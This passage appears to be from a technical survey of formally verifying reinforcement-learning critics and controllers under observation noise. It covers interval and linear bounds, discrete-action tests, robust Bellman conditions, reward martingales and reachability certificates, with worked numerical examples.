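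Control engineers know this problem well. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, point out that passing on only the controller's output range treats the controller as an adversary. The analysis then allows the controller to steer the wrong way, so it may fail to prove that a well-designed system is safe. Methods that pass on a function of the state instead of a range can retain the controller's helpful reactions, but they often need much more computation.

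Lipschitz constants have the same weakness. At x = 0 and e = 0 the value is 10. Moving x by 1 can change the value by at most 1 directly and 1 through the actor, and moving e by 1 can change it by at most 1 more. The bound is again 10 − 3 = 7, because a Lipschitz constant gives the size of each effect but not its direction, so the two effects of x are added when they should cancel.

### Keeping track of the shared state

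To get the correct minimum, the verifier has to remember that the same x enters the query twice. In zonotope notation, let x = β₁ and e = β₂, with both symbols between −1 and 1. The action is β₁ + β₂, and

s − a = β₁ − (β₁ + β₂) = −β₂.

The ReLU inputs now lie between −1 and 1, and a zonotope and a linear relaxation both give a lower bound of 9. A verifier that kept the symbols up to this point and then switched to plain intervals would get 8.

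Linear relaxation can do the same tracking backwards, from the output to the inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how the α,β-CROWN tool represents a whole expression as a computation graph, in which each node is one elementary operation. The graph may contain several networks. For this query, its inputs are x and e, and x reaches the critic both directly and through the actor. As the tool works back from the output, it adds up the coefficients that reach each node along all its paths. For s − a, the coefficient of x is +1 along the direct path and −1 through the actor, so the total is 0.

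The cancellation is only this clean because the actor is linear. Suppose instead that μ(o) = ReLU(o). For observations from −2 to 2, two lines enclose the action:

o/2 ≤ μ(o) ≤ o/2 + 1.

*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) uses linear bounds of this kind on a controller to capture its stabilising effect. Substituting o = x + e gives x/2 − e/2 − 1 ≤ s − a ≤ x/2 − e/2, so s − a lies between −2 and 1. Half of the state's effect cancels, and the lower bound on the value is 8, compared with 7 from separate boxes and a true minimum of 9.

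The bounds can also depend on how the user writes the expression. Jafarpour and colleagues show this with a function that includes the term (x₁ + x₂)², where both variables range from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 4, which is exact. If the user multiplies out the square first, each variable appears twice, and interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. It then combines a minimum of −2 for 2x₁x₂ with a minimum of 0 for each square, so the range becomes −2 to 4. An actor and critic are much like the expanded form, because their variables also appear repeatedly, and no one can rewrite them so that each variable appears only once.

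Tracking the wrong symbols is worse than tracking none, because it can make the bound unsound, while separate boxes give a bound that is conservative but sound. For example, if the verifier leaves out the noise symbol e, it computes the noise-free value, which is 10 for every state, but the noisy agent's value can be 9.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier needs two numbers to decide a threshold τ. One is a sound lower bound L on the value. The other, U, is the lowest value that a search has found by running both networks on actual pairs (x, e). The true minimum lies between L and U, which leaves three possible verdicts:

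- Proved, if L ≥ τ.
- Refuted, if U < τ. The pair that gave U is the counterexample.
- Undecided, if L < τ ≤ U.

For the gentle critic and the actor that copies its observation, the claim "the value is always at least τ" is true for τ = 8 and false for τ = 9.5. A search over x and e quickly finds a counterexample to the false claim, such as x = 0 and e = 1, where the value is 9. The table combines this search with each of the lower bounds. In the last row, the search also leaves out e, so it finds no value below 10.

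| Calculation | Lower bound | Verdict for τ = 8 | Verdict for τ = 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and e tracked through both networks | 9 | proved | refuted |
| Separate boxes, linear relaxation | 7 | undecided | refuted |
| Separate boxes, intervals | 4 | undecided | refuted |
| e left out | 10 | proved, but only for perfect sensors | proved, wrongly |

A loose bound leaves τ = 8 undecided, but it never produces a false answer. Leaving out e produces a false answer for τ = 9.5, and nothing in the output would warn the user. The bound of 7 still proves the claim for every threshold up to 7. All of these verdicts concern the critic's estimate, which may itself be wrong.

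The counterexample has to be a pair (x, e), because a state and an action chosen separately from the two boxes may never occur together. At state 1 and action −2, for example, the gentle critic gives 7, which is below 8, but no observation error leads to that action in that state. A program that accepted this point as a counterexample would wrongly reject a true claim.

This matters for methods that mix the two kinds of calculation. During training, Liang and colleagues compute a box of actions that noise might cause, then use 50 steps of gradient descent to search the box for the action with the lowest critic value. They found this accurate enough to train on. However, the result would not prove that the value stays above a threshold or that it falls below. Gradient descent may miss a lower value, so the value it finds is not a sound bound, and the actor may never take the action it finds,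 so that action is not a counterexample.

In practice, tools often search for a counterexample before trying to prove a claim. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN typically begins with projected gradient descent. It starts from many points, moves each one in the direction that lowers the value, and puts any point that leaves the allowed box back inside. If the claim is false, this search often finds a counterexample. If the search finds nothing, the tool makes one pass of linear bounds, which is enough to prove the easy true claims. If the claim is still unsettled, the tool starts branch and bound and keeps searching for counterexamples in each part. It returns "unknown" if it reaches the time limit without an answer.

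The actor μ(o) = ReLU(o) with a threshold of 8.5 needs the last stage. The search finds no value below 9 and the first bound is 8, so the claim is still undecided. One way to split the problem is at the ReLU's bend. If the neuron is active, the action is x + e and the earlier cancellation is complete. If it is inactive, the action is 0 and s − a is x, which lies between −1 and 1. The bound is 9 in both cases, which proves the claim.

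Claims with a small margin are the hardest to verify. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) verifies a controller together with a function that must decrease as the system approaches its resting point. Close to that point the decrease is almost zero, so only very tight bounds can confirm it, and the verification tool's splitting rule had to favour cuts there. A critic whose lowest value is just above τ is hard to verify for the same reason.

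α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions. Suppose the errors of two sensors satisfy |e₁| + |e₂| ≤ ε. This set is a diamond, and the box around it includes corners where both errors equal ε. With the method Li and colleagues use for such regions, the tool would check that every point of the box has either |e₁| + |e₂| > ε or a value of at least τ. Points outside the diamond satisfy the first condition, so they can't block a proof or serve as counterexamples.

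### Agents with a few discrete actions

Many agents choose from a short list of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller. Noise in the observation either leaves the chosen action unchanged or replaces it with another from the list, so the verifier must determine which replacements are possible.

The agent gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest one. In a DQN, the scores are the critic's own values, while other agents have a separate policy network. A verifier first computes a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ on each action's score over all allowed observations. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, then keep action i as possible only if

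uᵢ ≥ the largest of all the lower bounds.

If the agent chooses action i for some observation, then its score there is at least as high as every other action's score, and so at least as high as every lower bound. The upper bound uᵢ is at least as high as that score, so the agent can never choose an action that fails the test.

Here is the test for a DQN with three actions, where the verifier knows the true state:

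| Action | Score range under noise | Can noise trigger it? | Critic value at the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 6 | possibly | 5 |
| B | 5 to 7 | possibly | 6 |
| C | 1 to 3 | no | 2 |

The largest lower bound is 5, from action B. Action A stays on the list because it can reach 6, but C is ruled out because it cannot exceed 3. Without noise, the agent takes B, with a value of 6. With noise, it may take A. The lowest possible value is at least 5, so the verifier can prove any threshold up to 5. If it skipped the test and considered all three actions, it could prove only 2.

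The relevant value for A is 5 rather than 4, the lower end of its score range, because the environment carries out the action in the true state. If the true state could also lie anywhere in the same set of observations, the verifier would have to use the lower ends of the ranges for A and B, and the bound would fall to 4.

The test can keep an action that the agent never takes, because it compares one action's highest score with another's lowest, and these may occur at different observations. For example, the scores of A and B may rise and fall together, with B always ahead by 1. The agent then never takes A, and the true lowest value is 6. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly, as Gowal and colleagues do for classifiers, can reveal this. Until the verifier rules out A or finds an observation where the agent takes it, a threshold of 5.5 remains undecided.

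If C's range were 1 to 5, its upper bound would equal the largest lower bound, and the agent might choose C when the scores are tied. The test therefore keeps C, and the proven value drops to 2. Liang and colleagues use a similar test with a strict inequality, which would discard C. The difference hardly matters for training, but a proof has to include tied actions unless the tie-breaking rule excludes them.

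Some agents do not always take the action with the highest score, and instead draw one at random. Then C is possible at every step, and the quantity to bound is the average value over the agent's choices. Suppose the three ranges belong to a policy network that converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Oikarinen and colleagues obtain an action's highest probability by combining its own upper bound with the lower bounds of the others. For C this is

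e³ / (e³ + e⁴ + e⁵) ≈ 9%.

By the reverse calculation, B has a probability of at least 26%. In the worst case, A has 65% and C has 9%, so the average value is at least 0.65 × 5 + 0.26 × 6 + 0.09 × 2 ≈ 4.99. Action C is always possible, but it is too unlikely to lower the average much.

The list of possible actions also shows why overlapping score ranges are not necessarily a problem. A and B overlap, but swapping them loses only 1. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore penalise each overlap during training in proportion to the difference in value between the two actions, so training does little to separate actions that are about equally good.

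The same test can be extended to many steps. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, a program can try every possible action at every step, and the lowest total reward it finds is a lower bound on the agent's total under any allowed noise. But the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Two possible actions at each of 80 steps give about 10²⁴ sequences. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also propose a greedy version, which follows only the lowest-rated possible action at each step. It is fast, but it gives an estimate rather than a bound, because the lowest-rated action at one step may not lead to the lowest total.

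## When a bound on the critic is a bound on the reward

All the bounds so far enclose the critic's output, whether or not that output is accurate. Suppose a badly trained critic outputs 94 for every state and action. An exact verifier would prove that the output is always 94, even if the agent never earns any reward. Tightening the bound can't help, because it is already exact. Any guarantee about the return also has to account for how the environment behaves.

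### Where critics go wrong

A critic learns from a limited number of episodes, so its values contain random errors. Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, turns these into a systematic overestimate, because its training target uses the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) demonstrates the effect by adding noise with mean 0 to the values in the training target. Q-learning's estimates settled above the optimal values, while the noise made little difference to a method that averages over the policy's actions.

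More data reduces this overestimation only slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) studies a simple problem in which the agent chooses among k actions whose rewards have standard deviation σ. After n episodes of Q-learning with enough exploration, the expected overestimate is at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes.

The overestimates also build up because the training target contains the critic's own estimate for the next step, as *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) explains. If the overestimate of 0.5 from the example is added at every step and γ = 0.99, the final bias B satisfies B = 0.99(B + 0.5), so B = 49.5.

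Actor-critic methods have the same problem, since the actor moves towards actions whose values the critic overestimates. TD3, introduced by Fujimoto and colleagues in 2018, counters this by training two critics and using the lower of their values in the target, but it can underestimate instead. For agents with discrete actions, Double DQN counters overestimation by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial solution.

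*QSIM* (2026) measured this bias in simulated StarCraft battles, where several agents share a value function, by subtracting the actual discounted return from the value estimate. QMIX, a standard method for such teams, developed a substantial positive error during training.

Some newer methods subtract a penalty from uncertain value estimates. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) bases the penalty on uncertainty in the training targets. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that uncertainty is greater for interactions outside the training data. That assumption is relevant to observation noise, which can make the agent take actions it rarely tried in training. A penalty makes overestimates less likely, but it does not make the estimate a lower bound.

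Finally, a critic can be accurate about the wrong quantity. If the training episodes contain no observation noise, the critic learns the return of an agent with perfect sensors. Everett and colleagues assume their network has converged to the optimal values, which are also defined without noise. Liang and colleagues instead train a critic on the worst case. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) mixes the worst-case next value with an average over other perturbations. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) proves that repeated updates converge to a policy's true value under attack. That result applies to exact updates, but a neural network trained for a finite time still has some error.

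### A condition that connects the critic to the return

A verifier doesn't need to know how large the critic's error is in order to rule out overestimation. It can check a condition that involves only one step of the environment. Let F be any bounded function of state and action, such as a trained critic, and consider a region of states that the agent cannot leave under any allowed noise. Suppose that

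F(s, a) ≤ E[r + γ min over e of F(s′, μ(s′ + e))]

for every state s in the region and every action a that noise could cause there. E denotes the expected value over the environment's randomness. This is a robust Bellman inequality. It requires the current value to be no higher than the next reward plus the discounted value of the most harmful action that noise could cause in the next state. If it holds, F is at most the worst-case return.

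To see why, follow the agent from state s₀ and first action a₀. Whatever error occurs at the next step, the resulting value F(s₁, a₁) is at least the minimum in the inequality, so

F(s₀, a₀) ≤ E[r₀ + γF(s₁, a₁)].

The same argument applies to F(s₁, a₁), and after n steps it gives

F(s₀, a₀) ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿF(sₙ, aₙ)].

The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, because F is bounded and γ is below 1, leaving the expected return on the right-hand side. The argument holds however an adversary picks the errors within the limit, so it covers an adversary that remembers the whole episode.

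Because noise can affect the first action too, the guaranteed return from a state s is the lowest value of F(s, μ(s + e)) over the allowed errors e. If F is the critic, the verifier bounded this number in the earlier queries. The inequality allows the user to read that number as a bound on reward.

F can satisfy the condition without being pessimistic, because the worst-case return itself satisfies it with equality. Zhang and colleagues proved the underlying uniqueness result for state values. Their one-step calculation multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate value functions by at most γ, so it can leave only one function unchanged. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) uses the same kind of argument for policies with memory, where the perturbation changes the probabilities of the observations.

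### What a small error costs

A trained critic will rarely satisfy the inequality exactly everywhere. Suppose it fails by at most δ, so that F(s, a) exceeds the right-hand side by no more than δ anywhere in the region. Each step of the proof then adds an error of δ, discounted like a reward, and the total is

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

The worst-case return is therefore at least F(s, a) − δ/(1 − γ).

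For example, take γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the verifier has proved that the critic never outputs less than 94. The user wants a return of at least τ = 90. The correction is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the guaranteed value is 89, which does not prove the threshold even though the critic's bound exceeds it by 4. It does not refute the threshold either, since the actual return may be higher than 89. To prove the threshold, the user would need to reduce δ to 0.04 or raise the critic's lower bound to 95.

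The correction can be exact, even if it looks overcautious. Consider an environment with a single state, a reward of 0.89 at every step and γ = 0.99, which gives a return of 89. If the critic outputs 94, its one-step target is 0.89 + 0.99 × 94 = 93.95. The critic is within 0.05 of this target but overestimates the return by 5. With γ = 0.999, the same error of 0.05 per step could correspond to an overestimate of 50.

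In the three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, a critic that is perfect without noise gives the right action a value of 100 and the wrong one 99. Noise can always cause the wrong action at the next step, so the lowest next value is 99. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.01 for the right action and 0 + 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 for the wrong one. Both critic values are 0.99 too high, which makes the correction 99. Subtracting it from the critic's lowest value, 99, leaves 0, which is exactly the agent's return under the worst noise.

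A low training loss does not guarantee a small δ, because the loss is usually an average of squared errors over sampled states, while δ must cover the worst state in the region. A critic could miss its target by 0.001 almost everywhere but by 2 in a few rare states, and the correction would be 200.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up rewards. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar one-step result for the long-run average reward of a fixed policy when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In that setting, a failure of at most δ would lower the guaranteed average by only δ.

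### What the check needs

If the environment is deterministic, with next state s′ = f(s, a), the verifier can check the inequality with a single query. A value lies below a minimum exactly when it lies below every candidate, so the query is whether

F(s, μ(s + e)) − r − γF(s′, μ(s′ + e′)) ≤ δ

for every state s in the region and every pair of allowed errors e and e′. The expression contains the critic twice, the actor twice and the environment once. It is much harder to bound than the critic range in a small noise box, because s now covers the whole region in which the agent operates.

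The check also needs information that an ordinary critic query does not:

- **A model of the environment.** The verifier needs either the function f or a set that is certain to contain the next state. Training can manage with recorded transitions, but a proof has to cover transitions that nobody has recorded. If the environment is random, the verifier must bound the expected value on the right-hand side.
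- **A lower bound on the reward** for every step that could occur in the region.
- **A region that the agent cannot leave.** If the agent might leave it, F would have to be no higher outside than the lowest possible return. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that is −100, which would usually make the result useless.
- **A noise limit** that holds at every step.

*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) proves a continuous-time version of the bound, in which a function that never decreases along any trajectory and ends no higher than the final payoff gives a lower bound on that payoff. These conditions must hold everywhere in the stated region, so checking many sampled states is not enough, and the paper treats errors measured at sampled points only as diagnostics.

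### Reward martingales

Dapeng Zhi and colleagues verify a condition of this kind over whole regions in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*. Because their noise is random, they use an expected value instead of the minimum over e. They sum undiscounted rewards until the episode ends.

Their lower bound comes from a function h of the state that satisfies

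h(s) ≤ r + E[h(f(s, π(s + e)))]

in every state where the episode has not ended. Such a function is called a lower reward submartingale, because h plus the rewards collected so far never falls on average. If h is at most K′ in the terminal states, the expected total reward from s₀ is at least h(s₀) − K′. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound, h(s₀) − K, where K is the lowest value of h in the terminal states. The proof follows the agent step by step, as before. Without discounting, the last term no longer shrinks to zero, so the proof needs episodes to end after a finite number of steps on average.

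Zhi and colleagues train a new network to serve as h instead of verifying the agent's own critic. They check this network and train it further on the states where the check fails. The check evaluates the condition on a grid of states and adds a safety margin for the gaps between grid points. The margin is the grid spacing multiplied by L_h(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)), where L_h, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of h, the dynamics and the policy. The verifier bounds the expected value at a grid point by dividing the noise range into cells and applying interval bounds to each.

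The check also replaces the reward at every step with its smallest possible value. This doesn't loosen the bound if every step earns the same reward, as in standard CartPole, but it could make the bound very loose when rewards vary.

The experiments cover four small control problems. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine climbs a hill, are common reinforcement learning tests. B1 and B2 come from a set of benchmarks for control verification. The table gives examples of the noise added to each state variable.

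| System | State variables | Policy network | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | DQN, three layers of 200 ReLUs | Gaussian, σ = 0.1; uniform, ±0.2 |
| MountainCar | 2 | DQN, two layers of 200 sigmoids | uniform, ±0.1 |
| B1 | 2 | DDPG, two layers of 100 ReLUs | Gaussian, σ = 0.3; uniform, ±0.5 |
| B2 | 2 | DDPG, two layers of 300 tanh neurons | uniform, ±0.1 |

For each initial state, Zhi and colleagues ran 200 simulated episodes and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the total reward. They report that the certified intervals tightly enclose these results, but they plot the intervals without stating their widths. In MountainCar, the gap between the bounds showed no clear trend as the noise increased. Training encourages the bounds to stay within 0.1 of the best and worst simulated rewards, but not to be any tighter. The intervals may therefore be as wide as the spread between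 individual episodes, although they bound an average.

For CartPole, training and checking a lower bound took up to 38 minutes. With twice the grid spacing and smaller refinement steps, the procedure failed to produce an upper bound within the one-hour limit. Zhi and colleagues explain that a finer grid supplies more training data, which speeds up training and checking.

The paper also bounds the probability that a single episode's reward falls far outside the certified interval. The printed proof of these tail bounds has a gap because it replaces the probability of a large deviation over many steps with the probability of the same deviation in one step. This replacement is not valid in general. For example, a random walk with steps of +1 or −1 can be 10 away from its start after 100 steps but not after one. The bounds on the expected reward do not depend on this argument.

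### Values for reaching or avoiding a set

Researchers in another field, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, have verified learned value functions over whole regions, but these values measure the closest approach to a target or an obstacle rather than the sum of rewards. If a robot passes an obstacle at distances of 3, 1 and 2 metres, the value is 1, whatever rewards the robot earns. A proof about such a value can show that the robot avoids a collision, but not that the return stays above τ.

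Prashant Solanki and colleagues bound the error of such a network in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025). The true value satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which plays the role of the Bellman equation in continuous time. Suppose the network violates this equation by at most ε₂ everywhere and misses the correct values at the final time T by at most ε₁. The true value at time t then lies within

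ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

of the network's output. The error ε₂ accumulates over the remaining time, much as δ accumulates over the steps of an episode. Here the finite horizon keeps the total finite, since there is no discounting.

Solanki and colleagues use a constraint solver, dReal, to search the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, they retrain the network near that point and try again. They demonstrate the method on a double integrator, a point that moves along a line under a controlled acceleration, using a network with a single layer of 16 neurons. The solver took 1,367 seconds to certify a total error of 0.3. It found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds, and after retraining it certified that figure in 2,735 seconds. The best certified error was 0.243, which took another 5,537 seconds. They note that the solver limits the size of the network in practice, so the method probably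 can't certify the critics in common use, which have hundreds of neurons per layer.

A safety proof can also hold when the value function is inaccurate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use a value function V that is meant to be zero or negative exactly where the agent will stay safe. They verify that every state with V ≤ 0 is safe and that the next state also has V ≤ 0. An agent that starts in one of these states therefore stays safe forever, even if V is far from the true value.

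Yang and colleagues verified networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The final proof took from 0.5 seconds for a double integrator to 312 seconds for a robot dog that avoids an obstacle. To make the proofs possible, training often had to exclude safe states. The verified set contained about 96% of the safe states for a pendulum but only about 40% for a robot arm. For tasks with nonlinear dynamics, they replaced the equations with a neural network fitted to simulated data, so the proof applies to this learned model and may not hold for the real system.

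The robot dog also shows why verification matters. An earlier, unverified value network gave a negative value at the start of one trajectory, indicating that the trajectory was safe, but the dog later violated the distance limit. The verified network gave positive values along the same trajectory and so excluded it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on this training method but finds that isolated counterexamples improve the network only locally, so it proposes a more systematic search of the state space.

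Neither set of proofs covers observation noise. CARe allows worst-case disturbances in the dynamics, but the controller receives the true state, as it does in the work of Yang and colleagues. Covering noise would require the second safety property to hold for the next state f(x, μ(x + e)) under every allowed error e. A set with that property would also be useful for rewards, because it could serve as the region that the agent cannot leave.

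Other researchers replace the complete check with samples. *ConDR* (2026) estimates the error of a reachability network from 200,000 random points and, with 99.9% confidence, bounds it on 99% of the sampling distribution. The network violated the required inequalities at 1% to 3% of the sampled points, compared with 25% to 52% for two other methods. The paper does not call the result a formal certificate. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) similarly bounds the probability of certifying an unsafe state when states are drawn from a chosen distribution. The states where these guarantees fail matter more if the noise is adversarial, because it could steer the agent towards them.

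A critic can also be useful without being accurate. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses the critic's estimate to decide at each step whether to follow a learned policy or a fallback controller that provably reaches a goal and stays there. Under the paper's assumptions, the combined system keeps this guarantee even if the critic's estimates are wrong. The guarantee does not put a lower limit on the return.

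## How loose the bounds are and what tightens them

A fast verifier adds error even when the critic is perfectly accurate, because it usually reports a number below the critic's true minimum. The exact minimum is at least as high as the full linear-programming bound, which is at least as high as the fast linear bound. The sizes of the gaps depend on the network, the noise limit and the observation, so researchers have to measure them.

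### Gaps in a small critic

Everett and colleagues measured how loose Fast-Lin's bounds are on a DQN that steers a simulated vehicle past another moving agent. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and outputs a value for each of 11 steering actions. Noise affects only the two inputs that give the other agent's position, so they could sample the whole perturbation set densely and compare the lowest sampled value with the Fast-Lin bound. The two nearly coincided for small noise limits. For the largest limit in this comparison, the lowest sampled value of one action was 0.3 and the bound was 0.16. The true minimum lies between them, so the bound is at most 0.14 too low. An error of that size is noticeable in a task where reaching the goal earns 1 and a collision earns -0.25.

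Any threshold between 0.16 and 0.3 stays undecided.

A loose bound never produces a false guarantee, but it can change which action looks best. Suppose an agent takes the action with the highest lower bound. Action A has an exact minimum of 6 and a computed bound of 3, while action B has an exact minimum of 5 and a computed bound of 4.5. The agent takes B, and the guarantee of 4.5 holds, but A has the better worst case.

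The agent's choice depends only on how the bounds rank the actions. Everett and colleagues show that the agent chooses as well as it would with exact minima if the bounds are a strictly increasing function of those minima. If every bound were 3 too low, for example, the agent would still pick the same action.

Replacing Fast-Lin with the full linear program, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation, rarely changed this agent's decisions under moderate noise. Over 60 episodes, the two methods chose the same action in more than 99% of steps when ε was below 0.1. They diverged at larger ε, where Fast-Lin's bounds became much looser. Fast-Lin took an average of 1.85 milliseconds per decision on one desktop processor, compared with 0.30 for evaluating the DQN without bounds.

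### How noise and depth loosen a bound

A linear relaxation loses accuracy only at undecided neurons. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation ranges from c − r to c + r. If |c| < r, the neuron is undecided, and the vertical distance between Fast-Lin's two lines is

(r² − c²) / (2r).

For a neuron with c = 0.5, this gap is 0 at r = 0.4, 0.375 at r = 1 and about 0.94 at r = 2. At the low end of the range, the lower line is below zero by the full gap, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Everett and colleagues attribute the loose bounds at large ε to this error.

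In the first hidden layer, r grows in proportion to ε, so more noise widens the gap at every undecided neuron and makes more neurons undecided. If the centres c are spread evenly around zero, doubling ε doubles both the number of undecided neurons and their average gap. The total gap therefore quadruples, while the critic's true range often only about doubles.

Depth makes this worse, because a loose bound in an early layer widens the ranges of later neurons, which are then undecided more often and have larger gaps. In *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, Everett, Habibi and How (2020) measured the error of several methods, including interval bound propagation and CROWN, on shallow and deep networks. CROWN improves on Fast-Lin by choosing the slope of each neuron's lower line separately. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the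 interval method's lower bounds had 7 times the error of CROWN's. In a much deeper network with layers of the same width, they had almost 190 times the error.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines brings the fast bound closer to the linear-programming bound, but never past it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks, this limit applies to any method that encloses each neuron's activation function separately, including methods that work with the dual of the optimisation problem. They call it the convex relaxation barrier.

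To find out how much it matters in practice, they computed the best possible bound of this kind for a range of image classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a 1,000-node cluster. A classifier passes the test on an image if the correct class keeps the highest score under all allowed noise. This is a threshold query with τ = 0 on the differences between scores.

The table shows results for a normally trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, about the size of a small critic. The second column gives the share of test images with a known counterexample, and the others give the share that each method failed to prove safe.

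| ε | Counterexample found | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Full linear program | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| 0.05 | 53.4% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 99.4% |

At ε = 0.02, the exact solver failed to prove 13.5% of the images safe, and the linear program failed on 26.4%. The linear program therefore missed safe images making up at least 12.9% of the total. It proved 8.7% more of the total safe than the fast bound did, which is at most about 40% of the safe images the fast bound missed. The exact solver was little help at ε = 0.05, where it left about 41% of the images undecided after an hour each.

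Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest noise limit that each method could certify. For digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, this limit was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest noise with which an attack succeeded. This comparison used only ten images. The gap was smaller for networks trained to be easy to verify.

A critic with two uncertain state variables shows where the barrier comes from. For a fixed action, let

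Q = 10 − ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y),

where x and y each range from −1 to 1. The exact minimum is 8, for example at x = 1 and y = 0. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so the upper line for each ReLU is (z + 2)/2. At x = 1 and y = 0, both pre-activations equal 1 and each line allows an output of 1.5, so the linear program returns 7. The line is this high because it has to cover pre-activations down to −2. Yet when x = 1, neither pre-activation can be negative. A relaxation that looks only at z cannot use this fact.

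*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier by relaxing each ReLU together with the linear function that feeds it. In the example, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ −1 imply ReLU(x + y) ≤ 1 + y. In the same way, ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. The two outputs therefore sum to at most 2, which gives the exact bound of 8. Each inequality still concerns a single neuron but uses that neuron's separate inputs. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on such inequalities outperformed the strongest method that the barrier allows.

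Other methods relate several neurons at once. In the example, the sum of the two ReLU outputs never exceeds 1 + x, and this single inequality also gives a bound of 8. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN tightens its linear bounds with extra inequalities called cutting planes. Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that takes more computation, can also capture interactions between neurons in the same layer. On the small two-input network that Everett, Habibi and How tested, its lower bounds had an error of 0.120, compared with 0.215 for CROWN. Dividing the input set into smaller boxes reduced CROWN's error to 0.0013.

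### Splitting the input set

The two-neuron critic from the comparison of bounding methods shows why smaller boxes help. With the action fixed at 0, it is

Q = 10 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s),

and interval bound propagation gives a lower bound of 8 for states from −1 to 1. Now cut the interval at 0 and bound each half separately:

| States | ReLU(s) | ReLU(−s) | Interval lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 8 |
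| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 9 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 9 |

Every state lies in one of the halves, so the smaller of their two bounds holds for the whole interval. The bound rises from 8 to the exact minimum of 9, and the verifier can now prove a threshold of 8.5 that was undecided before. If the verifier cut at 0.5 instead, both neurons would remain undecided in the left part, and the bound would rise only to 8.5.

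In a larger network the best cuts are hard to see in advance, so Everett, Habibi and How use random samples to choose them. They first run the network on sampled inputs to find a range of outputs that certainly occur. They then compute bounds for the whole input set and repeatedly halve the input box whose output bounds extend furthest beyond the sampled range. The algorithm stops splitting a box once its bounds lie inside that range, because further splitting could not improve the result.

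One test of the tighter bounds used a collision-avoidance DQN with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, where the other agent's position was uncertain by 0.5 metres in each direction. In that example, the tighter worst-case values let the vehicle reach its goal in 7 seconds while still avoiding the other agent. The looser values were also valid bounds, but with them the vehicle took 9 seconds.

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) applies splitting to a controller that acts repeatedly on a physical system. Its basic method is faster than semidefinite programming but gives looser bounds. Using some of the saved time for splitting greatly reduces the difference in tightness.

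### What splitting costs

If the verifier divides each of d uncertain inputs into k parts, it has to bound N = kᵈ boxes. The earlier estimate for ε suggests that the error shrinks roughly with the square of the box width for linear relaxation and in proportion to the width for plain intervals. Splitting should therefore reduce the error by a factor of about N^(2/d) for linear relaxation and N^(1/d) for intervals.

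Everett, Habibi and How allowed 100 bound calculations per network, and their measurements fit this rule fairly well. The table compares the rule for N = 100 with their results on two networks, each with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Ranges in the table cover two strategies for choosing the next box.

| Method | Uncertain inputs | Estimated reduction in error | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
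| Intervals | 2 | 10 times | 6 to 9 times |
| CROWN | 2 | 100 times | 62 to 160 times |
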